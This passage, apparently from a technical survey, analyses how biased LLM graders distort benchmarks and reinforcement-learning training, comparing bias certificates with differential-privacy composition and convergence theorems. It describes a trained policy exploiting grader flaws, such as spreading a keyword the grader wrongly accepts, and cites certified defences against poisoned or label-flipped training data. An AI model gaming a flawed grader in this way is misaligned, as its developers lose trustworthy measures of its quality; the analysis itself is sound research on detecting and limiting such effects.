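The benchmark's result for OPT-125M illustrates the same difficulty. The model originally scored 0.12 with a narrow confidence interval, which Feuer and colleagues interpret as false confidence caused by bias. But a score near the bottom may well be right for a model with only 125 million parameters. Moving it towards the middle makes the scores less sensitive, and possibly less accurate.

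The tests also use a kind of sensitivity that the theorem doesn't cover. Besides reformatting responses, Feuer and colleagues measured *schematic adherence*, which is how well a grader's overall verdict follows from its scores on the separate criteria. They regressed the verdict on those scores and took √(1 − R²) as the sensitivity, where R² is the share of variance that the regression explains. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), which introduced schematic adherence, found that the criteria left more than 90% of the variance in the DeepSeek grader's verdicts unexplained, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.95. GPT-4o mini had an R² of 0.74, which gives a sensitivity of 0.51.

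A grader that departs so far from its own criteria is a poor one. But the proof requires a distance, in score points, between the gradings of two neighbouring batches, while the regression compares different scores within one grading and gives a result without units. A certificate that uses √(1 − R²) in place of Δ* is therefore unproven unless someone shows that √(1 − R²) is at least as large as the real Δ*.

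Feuer and colleagues then combined the sensitivities to several biases by taking their root mean square. They prove in an appendix that the largest sensitivity would cover every measured bias. The root mean square covers an alteration only if its kind is drawn at random. For sensitivities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the root mean square is 0.54, which is too low for a batch where every alteration is of the kind with a sensitivity of 0.9.

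### One batch, one grader, one estimate

Feuer and colleagues state that the certificate applies only to the fixed batch D and the chosen generator T. It extends to unmeasured biases only if their sensitivity is no larger than the measured sensitivity, which nobody can confirm without measuring them. They justify fixing the batch by assuming that the developer controls both the grader and its application. That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark, but in training the policy generates every new batch.

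The certificate also depends on the version of the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found, from 14,882 gradings, that a new version can change the zero point of the scores, their resolution and the direction of a criterion independently of one another. Sometimes a simple recalibration is enough. The paper recommends rescoring items if the new version ranks them differently, and withholding the new version's scores if it no longer distinguishes between items. It also proposes testing each new version on a fixed set of items before using it. A developer would have to measure Δ* again at that point.

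The certificate can also fail because Δ* is estimated from a limited number of alterations. Suppose that 2% of alterations move a score by 2 points and the others have no effect. The true Δ* is 0.28, but a sample of 50 alterations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none that move the score. The estimate is then zero, so the algorithm applies no shrinkage, and the real failure probability is about 2%, twice the certified 1%. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend a large sample or a safety margin, but they leave a proof that accounts for the estimation error to future work.

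A certificate also doesn't show that the grader is accurate. A grader that gives every response a 3 has a sensitivity of zero and gets a certificate without any shrinkage. A grader that accepts every confident wrong answer can also have low sensitivity if T changes only the layout. In the notation score = R + b + e, the certificate limits how much b changes between two versions of a response, but not how large b is.

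### How rating scales distort the measurement

A developer who measures sensitivity must separate the effect of an alteration from the grader's ordinary inconsistency. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does this by having each grader score the same items twice under identical conditions. The researchers then reverse the numbering of the rating scale, so that a 5 becomes a 1, but keep each level's description. After they convert the scores back, any drop in agreement beyond the repeated-run baseline comes from the numbering. In 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, reversal never improved agreement, and no grader was fully immune to it. Feuer and colleagues also measure ordinary inconsistency, using five repeated runs, but their settings include it in the sensitivity estimate instead of subtracting it. This makes the certificate more conservative but less specific to bias.

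The ends of the scale cause a subtler problem. Suppose new formatting makes a grader more erratic but no more or less favourable, so that it adds or subtracts one point with equal probability. A response with a score of 3 moves to 2 or 4, and the average shift is zero. A response with the maximum score of 5 can only stay there or fall to 4, so its average shift is −0.5. An auditor whose sample contains mostly good responses would report a nonexistent bias against the new formatting. The limit can also hide a real bias, because a response that already has a 5 can't move up when the formatting adds a point.

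*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage users' one-sided emotional attachment to them, reports an effect of this kind at the bottom of a scale. Its tests subtract the score of a control conversation from that of a conversation designed to provoke the behaviour. Two AI graders scored the same conversations, and the control conversations averaged 0.29 with the first and 1.21 with the second. The second grader's higher control scores left much less room for an increase. In one set of 24 comparisons, the first grader's scores gave 22 significant effects and one negative effect, while the second's gave 12 significant effects and eight negative ones. The two graders still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The researchers attribute the pattern to a floor effect and treat only the ranking as a general finding.

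Auditors can check for such an artefact. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether an earlier score influences a grader's new one, and found that scores mostly fell. Scores that started near the maximum of 5 fell more, as they would if a ceiling were contributing. But scores that started away from the maximum also fell, by 0.23 points on average, so the ceiling doesn't fully explain the result.

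Δ* also has the weakness of treating the step from 1 to 2 on such scales as equal to the step from 4 to 5, when most rating scales fix only the order of the levels. Citing work by Liddell and Kruschke, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that treating ordered ratings as evenly spaced distorts estimates of effects, and that more data doesn't correct the distortion.

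### Guarantees of agreement with people

A certificate of stability could be supplemented by a guarantee that the grader is right, or at least that people would agree with it. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) offers such a guarantee for graders that choose the better of two responses. The grader reports a choice only if its confidence reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. The guarantee is

Pr[the grader agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ] ≥ 1 − α

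Here α is the accepted rate of disagreement, unrelated to the shrinkage factor. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of a calibration set of comparisons that people have already judged.

To choose λ, the method starts from a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each threshold, it counts how often the grader disagrees with people and computes an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. If the grader disagrees with people in 10 of 200 confident cases, the observed rate is 5% and the 95% upper limit is about 8%, which would be acceptable for α = 10%. The method stops lowering the threshold when the upper limit exceeds α.

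A good measure of confidence matters because graders tend to overestimate how often people agree with them. *Trust or Escalate* simulates several human annotators by showing the grader a few examples of each annotator's past choices, and uses how far they agree as the measure of confidence. For GPT-4 Turbo, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10. To save money, the method starts with a cheap grader and passes a comparison to a stronger one only when the cheap one's confidence is low.

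In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo without abstention never met it. But the graders judged only 55.7% of the comparisons at that target, compared with 77.9% at a target of 80% and 28.9% at 95%. A developer who used the method in training would have no reward for the comparisons the graders skipped. The guarantee also assumes that new comparisons come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but a policy's outputs move away from that distribution during training.

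Even a guaranteed rate of agreement places little restriction on bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, define a grader's bias for a given model as its average score minus the average true score, where both scores are 0 or 1. If b is the share of the model's responses that are good, p the share of good responses that the grader accepts and q the share of bad responses that it rejects, then

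agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both reduce agreement, but they cancel each other in the bias unless all the errors are of one kind. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for agreement r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, provided the model produces enough bad responses to be wrongly accepted or enough good ones to be wrongly rejected.

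Suppose that 60% of a model's responses are good. A grader that accepts all of them, and also a quarter of the bad ones, agrees with the truth 90% of the time and reports a score of 70%. A better model has 70% good responses, but the same grader rejects one in seven of these and accepts no bad ones. Agreement is again 90%, but the reported score is 60%, so the grader ranks the better model below the worse one. In general, 90% agreement guarantees the correct order only if the true scores differ by more than 20 percentage points.

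A reversal is especially likely when the models are better than the grader. If a model is right wherever the grader is right, and also on some questions the grader gets wrong, the grader marks each of those extra correct answers as an error. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on questions with two possible answers, a grader ranks a set of such models in exactly the reverse of their true order. They also used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which were 79% accurate, to score the ten best models of July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that the rankings were heavily distorted.

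Developers can estimate the bias and subtract it if people score some of the responses. Suppose a grader's average score is 0.70 on 10,000 responses, and on another 500 its scores are on average 0.10 higher than human scores. The corrected estimate is 0.60. It has no systematic error, but the 500 human scores limit its precision.

The best possible correction makes the human scores equivalent to at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the grader agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation gives good responses. The 500 human scores are then equivalent to at most 1,000, even if the grader scores millions of responses. In their experiments, larger gains were rare and occurred only when a leading model graded much weaker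 ones.

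## Why bias certificates do not add up as privacy loss does

Feuer and colleagues prove their certificate for a single grading of a single batch. They mention privacy composition only in an appendix, where they relate it to their method for covering several kinds of bias at once, and they give no rule for several rounds. No one else seems to have published a composition theorem for grader bias since March 2026, at least among preprints. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examines optimisation against a biased grader, but in automated prompt search. A composition rule for the certificate therefore has to be derived from standard inequalities.

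### Adding up the tolerances

Suppose a developer certifies every batch in a run of T rounds with tolerance τ and failure probability δ. If no round exceeds its tolerance, the shifts add up to at most Tτ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one round exceeds its tolerance is at most Tδ. The whole run therefore has tolerance Tτ and failure probability Tδ, much as basic composition turns ε and δ into kε and kδ.

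With δ = 0.01, the failure probability reaches 1 at T = 100, which makes the guarantee empty. Privacy researchers can add up their δ because Gaussian noise makes large losses so rare that a tiny δ requires little extra noise. The certificate's δ comes from Markov's inequality, which makes the permitted shrinkage factor α proportional to τ√δ, so a tiny δ requires a much smaller α. To keep the total τ at 0.5 and the total δ at 1% over 10,000 rounds, the developer has to divide both per-round values by 10,000, which divides α by a million. The grader with Δ* = 0.2, which needed an α of 0.177 for one batch, would need about 0.00000018.

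A better derivation avoids adding up the failure probabilities. Root-mean-square distances also obey the triangle inequality, so T rounds with sensitivity Δ* have a total root-mean-square shift of at most TΔ*. Applying Markov's inequality once, at the end of the run, gives

Pr[total shift > a] ≤ (TΔ*/a)²

If shrinkage has reduced the sensitivity to 0.035 and the sensitivity stays at or below that level in every round, the total over 10,000 rounds is at most 350 points in root mean square, and it exceeds 3,500 points with probability at most 1%. This bound holds for any number of rounds, but it grows in proportion to that number and limits only score movement.

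### Batches that depend on earlier updates

That assumption is hard to check because each batch consists of responses that the current policy has just written. The developer can't certify round 500's batch until after the first 499 updates. It could measure Δ* again in every round. If the grader scores each response separately, grading 50 altered responses for every batch of 512 adds about 10% to the amount of grading. But small samples can miss rare, large shifts. At the earlier example's 36% chance of missing them, about 3,600 of 10,000 certificates would use an estimated sensitivity of zero.

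Even with perfect measurements, the batches would not be comparable. Policy change is measured by comparing a run with the bias to a run without it. After the first update, the runs have different policies, which write different responses. The second batch of one run is therefore not a lightly edited version of the other's, so the certificate does not cover the difference between them.

The privacy theorems avoid this problem by comparing steps with the same history. In Steinke's proof for steps that depend on earlier ones, the second step's loss is the log-ratio of its output probabilities under D and D′, given the same output from the first step. Both runs then continue from the same model, and their data still differ in only one record. This comparison is possible because, with noise, either dataset can produce the same first output. A biased and an unbiased grader give different exact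 scores, so the two runs have no common history.

The certificate's noise creates some overlap, but far too little. At α = 0.10, altering one item typically shifts its score by 0.020, and the largest permitted noise has a standard deviation of 0.006. The mean privacy loss, Δ²/(2σ²), is then more than 5 per batch and more than 50,000 over 10,000 rounds, even if only one item per batch differs.

The bound on a grader's remaining bias in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) also depends on a fixed distribution of responses. It applies if the grader is *multicalibrated*, which means that its average error over that distribution is small in many groups of responses and bands of scores at once. Training changes the distribution. The bound also divides by the share of responses in a given group and score band, so it tends to be weak for rare kinds of response. Training is likely to make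 a rare kind common if the grader overrates it.

### From scores to updates

Bounding how far scores move in every round would still not bound how much the policy changes. Privacy guarantees hold after any further computation because they limit probability ratios. Steinke shows that the ratio for a processed output is an average of the ratios for the original outputs that lead to it, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Further computation can turn a small distance between scores into a large one. If the pass mark is 0.5, scores of 0.499 and 0.501 are only 0.002 apart, but one response fails and the other passes.

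GRPO can magnify small distances in the same way, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the grader gives two of four equally good responses 3.2 instead of 3 because of their formatting. Shrinking the scores towards 3 with α = 0.10 turns each 3.2 into 3.02, but the advantages remain +1, +1, −1 and −1:

(αrᵢ + (1 − α)μ − αm − (1 − α)μ) / (αs) = (rᵢ − m) / s

The centre μ cancels in the numerator, and α cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the shrinkage used to obtain the certificate does not affect training.

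The added noise does affect the advantages. Noise of standard deviation σ on the shrunken scores changes them exactly as noise of σ/α would on the original scores. For the grader with Δ* = 0.2, the largest permitted noise is equivalent to 0.06 points on the original scores at α = 0.10, 0.2 points at α = 0.05 and 1.3 points at α = 0.01. A developer who shrinks the scores further to get a stronger certificate, and then adds the default noise, trains on the same bias with more noise.

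Dr. GRPO omits the division by s, so it does not cancel the shrinkage. But the shrinkage reduces the legitimate part of the learning signal as much as the bias, so it works like a lower learning rate. If the developer raises the learning rate to compensate, the bias returns in full.

### Constant bias against random error

Advanced composition owes its square-root growth to losses that nearly cancel. Some grading errors cancel too. Let Xₜ be the amount by which the grader's errors in round t favour long answers, averaged over the batch. Suppose that Xₜ always lies between −c and c and has a mean of zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. Hoeffding's lemma, which Steinke applies to privacy losses, then gives

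E[e^(λXₜ)] ≤ e^(λ²c²/2)

for every λ and every history. These factors multiply over the rounds, as in the moments accountant, and Markov's inequality turns the product into a bound on the total. The result is known as Azuma's inequality:

Pr[|X₁ + … + X_T| > c√(2T ln(2/δ))] ≤ δ

The rounds may depend on one another, provided that no history gives the next error a mean other than zero. Random errors therefore add up to about √T. If every Xₜ also contains a constant bias b, the total grows by a further Tb. The table compares the two parts for a bias of 0.01 and fluctuations of up to 0.1:

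| Rounds | Total from the constant bias | Limit on the fluctuations (δ = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 326 |

A bias one tenth the size of the largest fluctuation would be easy to miss in a single batch. After about 1,000 rounds, the accumulated bias exceeds the limit on the combined fluctuations.

Privacy loss also has a positive mean, but that mean shrinks with the square of ε, so a developer can keep the accumulated mean low by taking small enough steps. By contrast, dividing all of a grader's scores by ten divides both the bias and the fluctuations by ten, so the bias still overtakes the fluctuations after about 1,000 rounds.

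A grader's bias can persist over many rounds of GRPO even though the advantages in each group sum to zero. In privacy, the balance across outputs produces cancellation over time because each step draws only one output, whose loss is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, whereas GRPO uses every response in the group. If the grader favours length, long responses tend to get positive advantages and short ones negative advantages in every round, so the push towards longer answers persists.

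The certificate limits only the size of a shift, so it cannot separate constant error from fluctuating error. A certificate that limited the constant part b and the fluctuation c separately, for any batch the policy produced, would have a valid composition rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total shift over T rounds would be at most Tb + c√(2T ln(2/δ)). This would still be a bound on score movement, and its first term would grow in proportion to T.

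### Enough noise to hide the bias

Another way to repair the analogy is to use differential privacy itself. The developer adds enough noise to the scores that nobody could reliably tell whether they came from the biased grader or an unbiased one. Both graders can then produce the same noisy scores, so the two runs can share a history. The guarantee extends to the trained policy, whatever the algorithm does with the scores, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.

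An ordinary privacy guarantee covers a change to one record, but a grader's bias can affect many. Under *group privacy*, a guarantee of ε with δ = 0 weakens to kε when k records change. Gaussian noise does somewhat better if each grading gets its own noise. A shift of b in each of k gradings then amounts to a distance of b√k, because the squared shifts add up.

Consider a small training run of 150 rounds with 512 gradings each, or 76,800 in total, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the bias shifts every score by 0.05, the distance is 0.05 × √76,800, or about 13.9. Steinke's conversion for Gaussian noise gives

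ε_total = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), where ρ = 13.9²/(2σ²)

Noise with a standard deviation of 13.9 gives ρ = 0.5 and a total ε of about 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. For the same ε, hiding a shift of 0.05 in a single grading would take noise of only 0.05, while a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million gradings, would take noise of about 115. Reducing ε to 1 in the small run would take noise of about 74.

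Even this much noise gives a modest guarantee. Steinke relates the accuracy of the best possible test between two distributions to their *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the small run this distance is 0.38, so someone who saw all the noisy scores could identify the grader correctly at most 69% of the time. By post-processing, the probability of any outcome of training differs by at most 38 percentage points between the two graders. The average true reward, on the same scale from 0 to 1, can therefore differ by at most 0.38, which is more than seven times the original bias.

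The noise would also overwhelm the true reward. In a group where half the responses are right and half are wrong, accurate scores give the two kinds advantages that differ by 2. With noise of 13.9, the average difference falls to about 0.07, while random variation gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1. Training could average out some of this noise over many rounds, but the bias would emerge at the same rate as the true reward. In the mean of all 76,800 gradings, the noise has a standard deviation of 13.9/√76,800 ≈ 0.05. It hides a real quality difference of 0.05 across all the responses just as well as it hides the bias.

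This result fits the purpose of differential privacy, which Kairouz and colleagues describe as preserving individual privacy "while releasing useful aggregate information about the database". In the survey with 75% truthful answers, each answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but a statistician can use 100,000 answers to estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A preference for long answers that affects all of a grader's scores resembles this share. Both are facts about a whole population, and privacy mechanisms are designed to allow such facts to be learned.

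### Where the accounting works

Privacy-style accounting is much more useful when the distortion comes from a small part of the data. Several papers apply it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences and then serves as the grader.

The smallest unit to protect is a single preference label, which records which response a person preferred. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) randomises each label before the learner sees it, as in the survey. With ε = 1, the learner receives the true label with probability 73% and the opposite label otherwise. All later training is post-processing of these randomised labels, so one label's influence stays within the same bound however long training lasts.

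Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the whole record, including the prompt and both responses. They train the reward model with an (ε, δ)-differentially private method and then derive the policy without using the records again. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the final policy has the same ε and δ as the reward model. Training against this reward model for 10,000 rounds would therefore cause no more privacy loss than training for ten, as long as no round used the protected records.

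Cho and Sun add the noise to the reward model because policies are harder to make private. A policy's gradient contains the reciprocal of a response's probability, which has no upper limit, so clipping would often distort it. The gradient of their reward model has a fixed maximum length. They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the usual loss in policy quality. In experiments with Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google, their method outperformed earlier private methods at every privacy level they tried. But the guarantee limits only how much one record can affect the reward model, so if most raters prefer long answers, the model can still learn that preference.

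Similar reasoning covers a limited number of altered gradings. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider policies that learn from a fixed dataset of recorded actions and rewards. An attacker may change up to r items in it. If the training method satisfies the (ε, δ) inequality for any r changes, and total reward lies between 0 and B, then

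J(altered) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − Bδ)

J is the expected reward of the trained policy, so this is a direct bound on reward loss. For example, with J(clean) = 0.8, B = 1, ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the policy trained on altered data has an expected reward of at least about 0.49. Liu and colleagues report that their method can guarantee that performance falls by no more than 50% when up to 7% of the training data is altered, compared with up to 0.008% of the data in earlier work. However, a systematic bias can affect all the gradings.

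This kind of guarantee does not always require privacy noise. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. They assume that an attacker has flipped at most K of N labels. For the policies they analyze, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, flipping a label shifts the gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current weights. The developer can therefore calculate in advance which K pairs could do the most damage, and remove them.

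Yang and colleagues then compare a run on the attacked data with an ordinary run on clean data. If the two gradients differ by at most Δ at any given weights, the distance e between the two sets of weights follows the rule

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ημ)eₜ + ηΔ

where η is the learning rate and μ measures the curvature of the training objective. Each step adds at most ηΔ, but the curvature also removes a fraction ημ of the existing distance. The distance therefore never exceeds Δ/μ, however many steps the run takes, and Yang and colleagues convert this limit into a bound on the KL divergence between the two policies.

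A developer would want this kind of limit on policy change for a biased grader, but it holds only if the dataset is fixed and the weights stay within a bounded region. Even then, μ can be so small that the limit is loose. The bound on Δ also grows with the share of flipped labels. The general formula limits Δ to about 1.5% of the largest possible difference between two gradients if 1% of the labels are flipped, but it doesn't restrict Δ if half are flipped.

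The case closest to a biased grader is one rater who supplies many labels. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies n raters with m labels each. Under group privacy, a total of ε per rater leaves only ε/m for each label. With ε = 1 and m = 100, each label is truthful with a probability of only 50.25%. The bound on the reward model's error then grows with √m, even though the raters supply more data.

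Zhang and colleagues reverse this trend by averaging the gradients from each rater's labels, removing outliers and adding noise to the result. Their error bound falls with √m, but it also depends on n, because one rater's influence is easy to hide only among many others. A training run with a single AI grader has n = 1, so hiding that grader's influence means hiding the entire reward signal. A developer could divide the grading among 100 different graders and limit the influence of each, but this would not limit a preference for long answers that most of them share.

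## What a persistent bias does as updates accumulate

The bounds on score movement grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but the policy does not necessarily keep getting worse. If the grader gives long answers a small bonus but true reward falls as answers get longer, the policy lengthens its answers only until the loss outweighs the bonus. Whether harm levels off depends on how the bias enters each update and how strongly the true reward counteracts it.

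### The gradient of a biased reward

A policy-gradient method estimates the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ so that the average reward rises fastest. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, multiplies each response's reward by ∇log π(y), the gradient of the logarithm of the response's probability, and averages the results over a sample of responses. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, examine this estimate when a learned model supplies the reward. With a bias b in the reward, the expected estimate is

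E[ĝ] = ∇R̄(θ) + ∇b̄(θ)

R̄ is the average true reward and b̄ the average bias, both over the policy's own responses. With K independent samples, the mean squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient is

Var/K + ‖∇b̄(θ)‖²

where Var is the variance from a single sample. Random reward errors with mean zero add only to the first term. A larger sample shrinks that term and leaves the second unchanged, so updates behave like averaged scores in this respect.

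The bias affects training through the gradient of b̄, which is the average of b(y)∇log π(y). If b is the same for every response, this average is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. A grader that adds 0.2 to every score therefore has no effect on the expected update in REINFORCE. In GRPO, a bias has no effect if it is constant within each group, as Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) prove for a version without the division by s. A grader can therefore be generous on some prompts and harsh on others without doing harm, if it shifts the scores of all responses to the same prompt by the same amount.

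If a grader gives long responses a bonus of 0.05 and a share p of the responses are long, the average bonus b̄ is 0.05p. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of a long response is 0.05p(1 − p), which is 0.0125 when half of the responses are long but only about 0.0005 when 1% are. The bonus therefore pushes the model toward long responses most strongly when half are long, and only weakly when very few or nearly all are.

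Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, relate the gradient bias to *calibration*. Their grader scores attempts to repair software, and each score is meant as the probability that the attempt is correct. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the attempts with a score of 0.7 are correct. Shum and colleagues looked into this because two graders that were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts had very different effects in training: one supported steady improvement, and training on the other, which was much less well calibrated, collapsed. They write the bias in the expected gradient as the average of

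∇log π(y) · (r(y) − Pr[correct | r(y)])

If a grader gives 0.9 to attempts that are correct only 60% of the time, it pushes the policy towards them with 0.3 too much reward.

A calibrated grader can still bias the gradient, although Shum and colleagues conclude from this formula that it does not. Suppose 60% of the policy's attempts are correct and the grader gives every attempt a score of 0.6. The grader is calibrated, but its scores provide no learning signal, while accurate scores would. The formula misses this because it ignores differences between attempts with the same score. To remove the bias, the grader's errors would have to average to zero within every kind of response that an update can make more or less likely, and continue to do so as the policy's responses change. This requirement is close to the multicalibration discussed above.

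### A one-dimensional example

Let a single number x describe the policy, such as how far its typical answer length is from the ideal. The true reward is highest at x = 0 and falls by μx²/2 as x moves away. The curvature μ determines how sharply it falls, and the true gradient is −μx. If the grader's bias adds a constant 0.1 to the gradient and the step size is 0.01, each update gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.01 · (0.1 − μxₜ)

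The table shows x for a policy that starts at the ideal length.

| Updates | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 100 |

With curvature 1, the error x stops growing at 0.1, where the true gradient cancels the bias, however long training continues. With curvature μ, the limit is 0.1/μ. A smaller step size delays reaching the limit but doesn't change it. With curvature 0.01 the limit is 10, but for the first 1,000 updates x grows almost exactly as it does with no curvature. A developer who saw only those updates could not tell whether the error would ever level off.

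The loss in true reward, μx²/2, is 0.005 at the plateau for curvature 1 and 0.5 for curvature 0.01. With zero curvature, x drifts without limit but the true reward stays the same, as with the preference for British spelling. In this example, then, the bias reduces true reward most in directions where the curvature is small but not zero.

Random error again adds up much more slowly. Suppose the gradient error is drawn anew at each update, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. With zero curvature, it typically moves x by only 0.1 in 10,000 updates. With curvature 1, x fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.007, and a smaller step size reduces this.

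### Convergence theorems and their assumptions

*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) proves a general version of this result for gradient descent on a loss F, which here corresponds to the shortfall in true reward. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the squared length of the gradient's bias is at most m‖∇F‖² + ζ², where m is below 1. The part of the bias governed by m shrinks with the true gradient, so it slows descent without changing where descent ends, while the part governed by ζ persists.

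After T steps of size γ, with noise of variance σ² in the gradient, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most

2F₀/(γT(1 − m)) + γLσ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m)

F₀ is the initial shortfall. More steps reduce the first term and smaller steps reduce the second, but neither reduces the third. Descent therefore takes finitely many steps to reach a neighbourhood where the squared gradient is of order ζ². Ajalloeian and Stich also construct a case in which it cannot get any closer.

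A small gradient doesn't guarantee a small shortfall, because a policy can be on a plateau far below the best one. To bound the shortfall itself, Ajalloeian and Stich add the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*:

‖∇F‖² ≥ 2μF

Under this condition, the gradient is steep wherever the shortfall is large, so the bias adds at most ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) to the shortfall in the long run. With ζ = 0.1, μ = 1 and m = 0, this bound is 0.005, which equals the shortfall caused by the bias in the one-dimensional example.

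Without the condition, harm can grow with every step. In the paper's counterexample, the loss is |x| when x is above 1 or below −1, and the bias adds −2 to the gradient. When x is above 1, the true gradient of 1 would move x back toward 1, but the biased gradient of −1 moves it farther away. With a step size of 0.01, x moves from 2 to 102 in 10,000 steps, and the true loss rises at every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average loss can't exceed 1, but a loss of 1 would mean that every response is as bad as possible.

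Yang, Sarwar and colleagues prove a similar theorem for GRPO. They train agents that carry out machine-learning research, and replace the slow execution of each agent's code with a model that predicts the resulting score. If training uses only predicted scores, the expected shortfall after T steps is at most

(1 − γμ/4)ᵀ · Δ₀ + 32M²B²/μ + 4LγV/μ

Δ₀ is the initial shortfall, B is the largest absolute bias in any score, M is the largest possible length of ∇log π, and V is the variance of the gradient estimate from one group. The bias term, 32M²B²/μ, does not depend on the number of steps or the step size. With M = μ = 1 and B = 0.05, it is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

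These values are optimistic. The theorem assumes smoothness and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which fails even for a policy that chooses between a good response worth 1 and a bad response worth 0. If p is the probability of the bad response, the shortfall is p, and the gradient with respect to the log-odds has length p(1 − p). The condition therefore requires p(1 − p)² ≥ 2μ. If p can be anywhere between 1% and 99%, μ can be at most about 0.00005, and with B = 0.05 the bias term becomes 1,600. If p can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, no positive μ is small enough. The theorem explains why the harm could level off, but it gives no useful limit on its size.

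With enough training, this simple policy ends up always choosing the response with the higher biased score. If the good response's true reward is higher by 1, a bonus of 0.05 for the bad response still leaves the good one ahead by 0.95. If the true rewards differ by only 0.03, the same bonus puts the worse response ahead by 0.02. The harm levels off in both cases, at zero in the first and at 0.03 in the second.

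Yang, Sarwar and colleagues can also make the bias term shrink during training by executing the code for about 10% of the groups and repeatedly refitting a map from predicted scores to real ones. But their proof assumes that the bias depends only on the true score. A grader that prefers the longer of two equally good answers violates this assumption.

### Why random error mainly slows learning

As explained earlier, random error in scores of 0 or 1 rescales the learning signal by the factor

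J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this does to GRPO over a whole run. In their simplest model, p is the share of bad responses to a prompt, and it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which depends on p and on the two error rates. If J is positive, p falls towards zero; if J is zero, p has no systematic tendency to change; and if J is negative, bad responses take over. As long as J stays positive, random error affects the speed of learning but not the final outcome.

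Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect scores. Their equation supports this only for the middle of training. With both error rates at 25%, reducing the share of bad responses from 50% to 25% takes about 2.1 times as many steps as with perfect scores. Reducing it from 50% to 1% takes about 5 times as many, and to 0.1% about 14 times. When a policy is almost always right and the grader is perfect, the scores in a group hardly vary, so dividing by s magnifies the few remaining mistakes. False rejections remove this magnification by keeping the scores varied.

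Random errors can also affect a whole group at once. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) considers a grader that inverts every score in a group with a certain probability. Inverting the scores reverses the sign of every advantage, so with a probability of 20% the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. This factor of 0.6 equals J when both error rates are 20%. Before clipping, the expected update still points in the right direction.

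This result depends on the grader's errors being drawn afresh each time a prompt comes up. If the grader instead always inverts the scores for the same 20% of prompts, the overall error rate is unchanged, but J is −1 for those prompts and 1 for the other 80%. More training then makes the policy worse on the inverted prompts, unless what it learns from the others carries over. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments do not cover such persistent blind spots, and that total error rates are not enough to describe the learning signal.

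Even without fixed blind spots on certain prompts, J can change sign during training. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 10% of the policy's bad responses and wrongly rejects 20% of its good ones, so J is 0.7. Suppose also that it accepts every bad response containing a certain keyword, which the policy rarely uses at first. The grader accepts only 80% of good responses, so training favours the keyword. As the keyword spreads among the bad responses, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards −0.2. Rad and colleagues allow for changing error rates, but their equation then gives only the current direction of learning, so a positive J at the start of training does not determine where training ends.

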